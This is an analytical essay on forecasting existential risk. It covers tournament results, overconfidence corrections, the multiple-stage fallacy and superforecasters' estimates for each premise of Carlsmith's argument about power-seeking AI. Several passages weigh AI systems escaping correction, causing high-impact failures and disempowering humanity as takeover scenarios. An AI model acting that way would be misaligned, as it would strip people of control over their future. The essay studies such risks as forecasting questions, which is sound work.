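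The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000 (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*). The median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, compared with 6% and 1% for extinction.

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written by three of the project's researchers, describes the slow feedback on such questions as a basic obstacle for tournaments. It proposes reciprocal scoring as a substitute, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other people will forecast. The project's participants who were better at this gave lower estimates of every risk. That is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because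 predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. If so, the experts' 6% estimate would partly reflect who took part.

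### What happened on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, as shown by these probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

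| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

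If someone in 2022 had treated these four outcomes as independent and multiplied their probabilities, the superforecasters' figures would have given about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' about 1 in 500. All four happened, and the real chance of that was surely much higher than either product, because language models improved faster than people expected, which made every one of the outcomes more likely. For the same reason, the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate pieces of evidence about calibration.

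Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more than superforecasters. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A general tendency to underrate new technology therefore can't explain the AI result.

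Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Cooke's warning about pooled point forecasts applies less to medians, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are.

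The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about the long-run risks were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore didn't help to settle the argument about long-run risk, which the institute had hoped it would.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other people would forecast. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They may be right, but the pattern can also be explained without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans should give ordinary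 forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

### Where AI timelines stand now

Forecasts of AI progress have kept moving earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts had moved much earlier by November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

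The change came mainly from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Even forecasters known for expecting rapid progress had underestimated it. But METR's figure is uncertain, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace considered unsurprising, so this is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than a resolved question would be.

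Carlsmith's 65% for timelines now looks much too low, since his deadline was 2070. Raising it to 100% with his other estimates unchanged would increase the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. His other links might change as well, because systems that arrive in 2027 leave less time to solve alignment than systems that arrive in 2060. The resolved questions provide no direct evidence about those later links, because they covered what AI could do and not whether people would keep control of it.

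### Correcting for overconfidence

If forecasters are consistently overconfident, we can correct their probabilities by moving them towards 50%. One simple way is to multiply the log-odds by a constant below 1. With a factor of 0.7, a stated 90% becomes 82%, and a stated 99% becomes 96%. The quiz answers described in the first section would have needed a much stronger correction. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.2.

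Correcting each link in Carlsmith's chain changes his 65% figures to 61%, his 80% to 73%, his 40% figures to 43% and his 95% to 89%, which multiply to 4.4%. Applying the same factor instead to the product of his original figures, 5.1%, gives 11.5%.

| Factor applied to log-odds | Applied to each link | Applied to the final figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 (no correction) | 5.1% | 5.1% |
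| 0.7 | 4.4% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 50% |

The two corrections move the total in opposite directions. As with noisy judgement, the effects of pulling each of Carlsmith's links towards 50% largely cancel, but pulling a small total towards 50% raises it a lot. The bottom row shows the extreme case, in which someone knows nothing and answers 50% every time. Six such answers multiply to 1.6%, whereas a single estimate of the total gives a 50% chance of catastrophe.

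Where to correct for overconfidence depends on where it arose. If someone's past answers to yes-or-no questions of middling probability were too extreme, and they judged each link in the same way, the correction should apply to the links. If they estimated the total intuitively and then chose probabilities for the links to match, it should apply to the total. Correcting both would adjust for the same overconfidence twice.

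Shrinking towards 50% is also doubtful because 50% is a poor guess for a rare event. If comparable dangers had led to catastrophe 1% of the time, shrinking the final 5.1% towards 1% by the same factor of 0.7 would *lower* it to 3.2%. But nobody has a collection of comparable dangers from which to calculate that 1%.

The factor depends on the person and the task. It can be above 1 for an overcautious forecaster, whose estimates would need to move closer to 0 or 100%. *Forecasting tournaments* notes that a tournament rewards forecasters for moving quickly towards those extremes when they have good reason to. The 0.7 here is only an illustration, because no one has measured a factor for estimates like Carlsmith's.

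### Why rare events are so hard to check

Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of many independent events, and none of them happens. After n events, the probability of seeing none, if 1% was right, is 0.99ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a claim when the result would have had less than a 5% chance, so we need

0.99ⁿ < 0.05

which requires n to be at least 299. It therefore takes about 300 comparable cases without a single occurrence to reject a rate of 1%. For other small probabilities, the number is about 3 divided by the probability.

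| Stated probability | Cases with no occurrence needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 38 resolved tournament questions had been about events with a true chance of 1%, there would still have been a 68% chance that none of them happened. It is just as hard to test which of the tournament's median estimates for extinction by AI is more accurate, the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' roughly 0.4%. According to Astral Codex Ten, survival until 2100 would barely show which group was right. It would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

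Forecasters could test whether their 1% forecasts are too high by forecasting 300 rare events, such as sudden coups or freak weather. This would show how well they handle small probabilities in general, but the cases must be independent, and skill at those subjects might not carry over to AI. Testing links estimated at 40% or 65% would take far fewer cases. For Carlsmith's disempowerment link, however, each case would have to be a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

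## The dispute over whether estimates in stages come out too low

Few of the forecasts with known outcomes came from multiplying the probabilities of stages. In the most famous one that did, from August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Trump won the nomination, and people who estimate existential risk have argued since about whether Silver or the method was to blame for the low estimate.

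### Six stages at 50% each

Arbital's explanatory article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages as free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. During heightened scrutiny, voters would start to weigh a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, according to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, and in the endgame party leaders might try to block Trump's nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying 50% across six stages gives 1.6%.

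By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prices on prediction markets, where people bet on such events, implied about 75%. On one market, PredictIt, the implied chance fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April (Athavaley, 2016, *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*), but that was still well above 25%.

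Silver's forecast had risen to 12% or 13% by late January, just before the voting began, according to Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016). Four remaining stages at 50% each would have implied about 6%, so he had moved away from his estimate in stages by then.

Market prices from that April help locate the error in the last two stages. HuffPost reported a 50% chance that the party convention would need a second ballot, and a 12% chance that it would need one and Trump would win it. If Trump was almost certain to win any contest that ended on the first ballot, his total chance was about 62%. The market odds that he would win enough delegates were therefore roughly even, as in Silver's estimate. The total was higher than Silver's 25% because Trump was nearly sure of the nomination with enough delegates, which adds 25 points, and could still win on a later ballot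 without them, which adds the other 12.

Silver wrote in May that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate (quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016). In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) agreed with Silver that Silver hadn't built a real statistical model. The six 50% figures were closer to a pundit's guesses, so their failure is limited evidence about a chained estimate that someone has worked on for months.

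It is also a single case. Trump's win was six times as likely if his chance was 12% as if it was 2%, which is evidence against Silver's 2% estimate. It is much weaker evidence against multiplying stages in general, because people remember this forecast for having failed and rarely write about candidates who were given a 2% chance and lost.

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the complex-systems institute NECSI, raises an objection that doesn't depend on how the race turned out. Trump's rivals faced difficulties too. Somebody has to win, so the candidates' chances must add up to 100%, but if each candidate had to pass six stages at 50%, that would take 64 candidates. Some of the stages look specific to Trump, so this doesn't refute Silver's 2% estimate, but it suggests that he never compared it with the other candidates' chances.

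### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

In a Facebook post that March, Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a small number. He earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people can present it as a precaution against overrating conjunctions. He says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to.

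He mainly objects that people multiply probabilities that aren't properly conditional. He suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, instead of a Trump who had already been winning for weeks. Knowing that the probabilities should be conditional isn't enough to prevent this mistake, because people update a great deal when they see a surprise happen but much less when they only suppose it has.

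Adapting the earlier example of a dangerous and a fairly safe world shows how large the update can be. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, who would pass each stage with 90% probability, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one, who would pass each with 45% probability. His chance of passing the first stage is then 49.5%, almost exactly Silver's figure. Ordinary candidates rarely pass four stages, so once Trump has done so, there is a 64% chance that he is a strong candidate and a 59% chance that he passes the last two. As of August, his chance of passing all six is 6%.

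In the model, a low forecast in August and a high one in March are both correct. Arbital similarly concedes that Silver may not have been wrong to start with a low figure. The more likely mistake was to think that if Trump got through four stages, he would still have at best an even chance at each of the others.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid high probabilities. The market's 74% had to come from something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and an 80% chance at the convention. Without the market, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know the research on overconfidence. If nobody is willing to write such numbers, adding stages can push the estimate for any outcome towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add them. This complaint is most convincing when every stage is nearly certain, because a pull towards 50% raises any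 probability that should be lower than that. This is why the effects largely cancelled in Carlsmith's chain.

Finally, people forget that the outcome may be reachable in other ways, without every stage happening. Yudkowsky thought this mistake was not critical to Silver's forecast. The second-ballot prices suggest that it had some effect, though less than the mistake in conditioning.

### Kaufman's reply

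Yudkowsky ended his post with a second example, the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong, given each a probability, and concluded that success was unlikely. Yudkowsky called the page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

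In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional and that a footnote had explained this. For example, his figure for his cryonics company failing was the chance that it would fail given that society had not collapsed. He thought the only plausible route to revival was to scan the brain and run it as a simulation, and he put the chance of the main alternative, repairing the frozen body, at under 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had set a threshold in advance above which he would have signed up.

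He conceded more on two of the criticisms. His first version had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone had a 75% chance of causing failure, and he later corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several unlikely things happen and to adjust later estimates to match. He had tried to do this when he gave a low probability to simulation being too expensive, since a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he called the difficulty a real downside of this kind of modelling and a reason to take its predictions less seriously.

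A reader of Yudkowsky's post explained why people may fail to adjust later estimates for the success of earlier steps, even when they try. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make most of the later dangers smaller. Nobody can search for such explanations separately for each of thirty steps.

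Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as seeing an advertisement, visiting a site and buying something. He wrote that the results are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall rate. This is a fair example of multiplication working, but a business can count how many people pass each step, and nobody can do that for Carlsmith's links. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is encouraging, but it is one person's memory, and short-range questions like the project's seldom need six steps.

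Kaufman's strongest point was that two examples can't show whether estimating in stages helps or hurts. He asked readers for more examples. The trials of splitting questions described earlier don't settle it either, because there are still too few of them and their questions are too unlike questions about extinction.

### Ten links and ten routes

The reluctance to write extreme probabilities is the easiest fault to quantify. Suppose an outcome needs ten things to go right, and each has a 98% chance given the ones before it. The correct probability of the outcome is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Someone who never writes more than 90% gets 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, even though each answer is only eight points too low and looks reasonable by itself.

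The table gives the highest total that a person can reach with such a cap, even if they are sure of every link.

| Highest probability the person will write | 3 links | 6 links | 10 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 8% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 79% |

The same reluctance makes estimates too high when they combine alternative routes to a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Someone unwilling to give anything so uncertain less than 5% gets 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Moving from 1% to 5% is almost the same distance in log-odds as moving from 98% to 90%, about 1.7 units, so the same reluctance can produce both mistakes. Kaufman gives the simpler example of a person who puts the chance of war at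 50%, then gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. The last two answers imply a chance of war above 50%, unless the person thinks the two wars would only happen together.

People who call the case for an AI catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that the catastrophe could happen in many ways, seldom write down a probability for each way. This makes the mistake harder to catch than in a chained estimate, where anyone can look at the numbers.

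A long list of requirements therefore makes either disaster or survival look unlikely, depending on which outcome has to meet them. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, applies this to an argument for doom. Doomimir, the pessimist, says that perhaps two dozen things will change as AI systems go from weaker than humans to stronger, and that developers won't get all of them right on the first attempt, so humanity will probably lose. Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, with survival now the outcome that has to pass every stage.

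Simplicia gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%, split into 24 parts. Someone who gives each part 95% gets only 29% for the whole claim. To get 90%, they would have to give each part 99.6%, which few people would dare to write. She also points out that one could once have "proved" that no program would ever make pictures people like, since it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right together. Such programs now exist, because whatever lets a program learn one of these also helps with the others.

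However, conditioning on the earlier steps doesn't always raise the probability of the later ones. A reader of the dialogue noted that developers who discover three problems only after each has occurred are less likely to prevent the fourth. Developers who had prevented all three would deserve more trust. Both teams might have got past the same three problems, so a forecaster needs to imagine how the earlier steps happened as well as assume that they did.

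### Soares's review of Carlsmith

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the complaint to the running example, Carlsmith's report. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) praises the report but argues that its 5% estimate is far too low. Soares argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, their answers drift towards 50% each, and the total drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of steps.

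Carlsmith anticipated this worry in his report, warning that conditioning is difficult and that reluctance to give high probabilities can make the total depend on the number of premises. His appendix restates the argument in three ways. One, the three-premise version mentioned earlier, still makes every premise a step towards catastrophe. The other two, with three and six premises, list reasons why things will be fine. Both give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which again leaves about 5%.

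If the number of steps had determined the total, the three-premise version should have come out well above the six-premise one, and it didn't. This is weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he already knew his answer and tried to keep the versions consistent. He also says he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises. A fair test would give each version to different people.

The positive versions help less than they seem to, because in them humanity survives if any one of the listed claims is true. Soares points out that 50% answers to six such claims give a 63-in-64 chance of survival, which is the same result as before. He wanted an account in which survival also depended on several conditions all being met. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%,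 75% and 60%, survival is only 22.5% likely. Carlsmith found the exercise useful but objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For instance, a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

Soares also tested the effect on himself. His quick answers to the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower total, and he got 69%. His total fell by eight percentage points even though he believes the fallacy is real and was watching for it. One person's rough figures are weak evidence, but they suggest that the effect can be modest. The drop is much smaller than the 64-point gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5% on the same six premises.

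Carlsmith attributes that gap to a substantive disagreement. He gives some weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions, so he has real doubts about premises that Soares rates above 90%, and the doubts add up. Soares could answer that these doubts are just the drift towards 50% he objects to. Four of Carlsmith's six figures do lie within 15 points of 50%, but someone who was honestly unsure would also give figures like these, so we can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right.

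### Which faults belong to the method

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct probability that every stage happens. In that sense, estimating in stages is not a fallacy. A reader of Yudkowsky's post on the "multiple-stage fallacy" complained that the name blurs the difference between splitting a claim into stages and making mistakes while doing so, which lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it.

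Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes need many things to happen, and forecasting them directly can hide this. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, which anyone should split into parts to estimate. The laboratory evidence supports him, since people who judge a combination of events by feel usually overestimate its probability.

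A chained estimate leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so it gives only a lower bound, and it is a mistake to read it as the total risk. For Carlsmith's argument, the effect of this mistake seems limited. Almost any story in which AI takes over includes serious damage, disempowerment and catastrophe, so the routes he leaves out are mainly those that don't fit his premises about incentives and alignment difficulty. He doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up as much as half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his 5% estimate.

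Reluctance to write 98% when one believes it is also the user's error, but the method makes it worse, because a ten-link chain repeats the error ten times, while a direct estimate makes it once. Using fewer links helps, and so does checking whether splitting any link further would lower the total. If it would, the person is probably assigning the pieces lower probabilities than they believe. Carlsmith's chain is fairly short and only its last link is above 80%, so reluctance to write high probabilities affects his total only if he felt surer than he wrote.

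Poor conditioning is the most serious fault for a chain like Carlsmith's. Strictly speaking, it is the user's error, but the method relies on conditioning, which people do badly, and each added link requires more of it. Carlsmith said he was thinking of changing the disempowerment premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more correlated than he had allowed. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 60%, for example, would raise his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

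He suggests finding any factor that might affect several steps at once and making it a separate premise. In Silver's case, this would have been "Trump is a really effective campaigner". For AI, he names very rapid progress, general incompetence in the world's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff". If a pessimist had been right about the first four steps, that would be a reason to trust them about the fifth, even for someone who still couldn't follow the argument. The forecaster can then work through the chain with and without the factor and average the two results. This takes more work than multiplying six numbers, and it fails if nobody has thought of the important factor.

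Soares's idea of giving survival its own stages allows an easier check, which is to add the results of the two chains, much as one would add up the candidates' chances in an election. Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5% for survival leave 72.5% unassigned. Some of that belongs to routes that neither chain describes, and some may be due to estimates for individual links that are too low. The check can't show how much comes from each, but so large a remainder is good reason not to read either product as the probability of its outcome.

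## What superforecasters did with a six-step estimate

If multiplying the probabilities of several premises gives people a lower overall probability than they believe, asking them for both the overall probability and the probability of each premise should reveal the difference. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, asked a group of them for both, using Carlsmith's six premises. Most of the individual answers are public, so anyone can check whether each person's overall probability matches the product of their estimates for the premises, and which premises the forecasters disagreed about.

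### Two rounds of forecasts

The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, started the project in 2022. After the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over and paid for it through a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, read Carlsmith's report and answered the questions alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and others joined in. The forecasters made a final round of updates in May 2023.

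| Link | Carlsmith | 21 superforecasters, September 2022 (median) | Larger group, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the figures above** | **5.1%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
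| **Stated total** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the last three. Combining their May figures for the first three steps with his for the last three gives a total of 10%, while combining his first three with their last three gives 0.1%. They mostly accepted that people will build dangerous systems but doubted that those systems would do enormous damage or take over.

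Lowering the disempowerment estimate from 40% to 5% makes the largest difference, dividing the total by eight. The estimate for the catastrophe link moved further in log-odds (3.3 units, against 2.5), but that change divides the total by only 2.4. This is still a larger effect than the link's weight of 0.05 implies, because the weights are accurate only for small shifts.

The report that the superforecasters read contained Carlsmith's own probabilities. If those anchored their answers, the superforecasters would have disagreed with him even more without seeing them.

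### Why the medians don't multiply

In May 2023, the superforecasters' stated total was about five times the product of their median estimates for the six steps. A median total can differ from the product of the step medians even when every forecaster multiplies correctly, so this gap is not by itself evidence that multiplying stages gives too low an answer.

| Person | First link | Second link | Total |
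|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **20%** | **20%** |

Each person's total is the product of their own links. The median total is 20%, but the medians of the links multiply to 4%, which is also a fivefold gap.

In the earlier round, in September, the gap went the other way. The medians multiplied to 0.9%, while the median total was 0.3%. By the later round, the product of the medians had fallen to about a quarter of its September value and the median total had roughly tripled, although the two groups were not the same people. Anyone who looked at only one round could draw a confident conclusion about the multiple-stage fallacy that the other round would contradict.

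The same caution applies to Good Judgment's supplementary questions. The larger group gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if it does, loss of control of it will lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, which is more than the 1% they gave Carlsmith's scenario, but the later deadline and the broader description could account for the difference. The same group gave an 80% chance that APS systems will exist by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith points out that the two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but he leaves open whether that difference justifies so large a gap.

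### Each person's total against their own links

Comparing each person's stated total with the product of their own links avoids the problem with medians. In the September data, thirteen of the 21 totals match the product, apart from rounding or a very small difference. A fourteenth person wrote "less than 1%", which is consistent with a product of 0.01%. Three rows don't allow a fair comparison. One forecaster skipped a link, one gave the total as "20% or around 0%", and one answered everything twice, under two definitions of strategic awareness, so the public figures are averages. That person's average links multiply to 0.005%, against an average total of 0.1%, but as with medians, the product of the averages doesn't have to equal the average total.

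That leaves four people whose totals differ from their products.

| Forecaster | Product of links | Stated total | Stated total ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

In both large mismatches, the total is higher than the product of the steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But people also overrated conjunctions in experiments, so either the total or the product could be wrong. Expert 9's total is even higher than the 10% for catastrophe, which is one of the steps, and a product of probabilities can't be higher than any of them.

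A possible explanation is that some forecasters judged each step from today, without supposing that the earlier steps had happened. Expert 4 gave 7% to high-impact failures, 5% to disempowerment and 6% to catastrophe, and stated a total of 5%. As conditional probabilities, these would mean that if AI permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, there would be only a 6% chance that this was an existential catastrophe, which is very odd. As unconditional probabilities, they make good sense: a 7% chance of a major failure, and a slightly smaller chance of one that ends in existential catastrophe. Expert 9's 40%, 15% and 10%, with a total of 15%, fit the same pattern.

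If that is what happened, the product counts the same doubt about AI takeover two or three times, and the stated totals are closer to what these two people believed. It would be a clear case of wrong conditioning, and it would have made one product 700 times too small. The numbers can't prove this, since someone might really think that rule by AI systems would probably be fine, and Expert 4 declined to publish a written review.

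The thirteen matching totals are weaker evidence for the method than they look, because a forecaster who gets the total by multiplying will match the product exactly, whatever they would have said if asked for the total first. Good Judgment tried to address this multiple-stage fallacy by asking the forecasters whether the product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. But the forecasters answered this after estimating the six links, and someone who has just seen a product of 0.3% cannot easily say what they would have guessed without it. Asking half of the group for the total first would have been a better test.

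Twelve other reviewers answered a very similar survey for Carlsmith, and nine of them gave usable figures for all six links. Eight of the nine gave totals close to the product of their links. The ninth, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a total of 65%, though his links multiply to 44%. According to Carlsmith's summary, Kokotajlo was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he seems to have raised his total on purpose. His adjustment was a factor of 1.5, far smaller than expert 4's 700, but his links were already so high that no adjustment could have much more than doubled the total.

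### Which links drive the disagreement

The superforecasters' products range from 16% to about 1 in 57 million. We can use ln P again to find which steps account for the spread.

Take one link, such as disempowerment. For each forecaster, measure how far the logarithm of that link is from the group's average, and how far ln P is from its own average. Multiply the two distances, then average the results over all the forecasters. This is the covariance of the link with the total. It is large when people who gave that link a low figure also ended up with a low total. The link's share of the spread is

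share of link i = covariance of ln pᵢ with ln P / variance of ln P

The logarithms of the links' probabilities add up to ln P, so their covariances with ln P add up to its variance, and the shares add up to 100%. A link's share can be negative if people who gave that link a low probability tended to have a high P.

Three of the 21 rows are unusable here. One contains a 0%, which has no logarithm, one lacks an answer for alignment difficulty, and one is the averaged forecast. The second column of results also omits AI experts 1 and 8, who had the two lowest totals.

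| Link | Share of the spread, 18 forecasters | Share without the two most extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 2% |
| Incentives | −1% | 1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 3% | 17% |
| High-impact failures | 42% | 27% |
| Disempowerment | 34% | 39% |
| Catastrophe | 22% | 14% |
| **Last three links together** | **98%** | **80%** |

(The first column adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

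The two extreme forecasters account for 57% of the variance. Expert 8 put high-impact failures at 0.001%, and expert 1 put both disempowerment and catastrophe at 0.1%. Alignment difficulty, the link Carlsmith's report discusses at the greatest length, explains very little of the variance until these two forecasters are excluded.

With so few forecasters, the exact shares depend heavily on who is included. Dropping the next lowest forecaster as well, whose links multiply to about 1 in 450,000, reduces the last three links' share to 71% and raises timelines' share from 2% to 11%. The main result still holds. If anything, the calculation understates it, because the excluded 0% was an answer about disempowerment, and a 0% there makes the whole estimate zero whatever the other five links are.

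The result also depends on who is in the group. The philosopher David Thorstad's total was about 1 in 5 million. Without him, the last three steps account for only 53% of the spread among the reviewers. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about a quarter each, and timelines for a fifth. The remaining eight reviewers disagreed less overall, with totals between 0.4% and 44%, but their disagreement was spread over more of the steps.

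The logarithmic scale suits a product, but it treats the difference between 0.001% and 0.01% as equal to the difference between 1% and 10%, although only the second would matter much to someone deciding how to spend money. The scale also changes the group's answer. Among the 18 usable products, the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.05%, the median is 0.2%, and the ordinary mean is 1.6%. Three people's estimates account for 90% of the ordinary mean.

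### What the catastrophe link was asking

Some of the spread may come from different readings of the questions. The median answer for the catastrophe link was 20% among the ten AI experts and 96.5% among the ten non-experts, and AI expertise gives no obvious reason to consider a permanent loss of control over the future tolerable.

Serious arguments support a low figure. In Carlsmith's summaries of the other reviews, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this link 50%, arguing that the values of AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only slightly wrong and might be better than human values. Christian Tarsney, who gave 80%, thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans should have handed over power anyway. But Carlsmith marked one anonymous reviewer's answer, far below 0.1%, as a possible misinterpretation of the premise. Expert 1's 0.1% may reflect the same mistake, especially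 since it is identical to that person's figure for disempowerment, though their total does match the product of their step estimates.

Failing to condition on earlier steps would distort the estimates for the last three links most. Forecasters have little to suppose early in the chain, but for the last link they must suppose that AI systems have already taken over the world, which most of these forecasters considered very unlikely. Someone who can't fully suppose this will give a low number because they doubt the premise. So the concentration of disagreement in the last three links could reflect real differences of opinion, poor conditioning, or both.

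A link's share of the spread also doesn't measure its share of the error, because the spread doesn't reveal a bias that everyone shares. If all 18 people had given disempowerment a third of the correct figure, every product would be too low by a factor of three, but the spread would be the same. For example, the timelines link contributes little to the spread, but the superforecasters' answers ranged from 5% to 90%, and AI has since advanced so fast that nearly all of them now look too low.

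### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith wrote that he lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The written arguments he engaged with hadn't moved him much. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so he had partly taken that into account.

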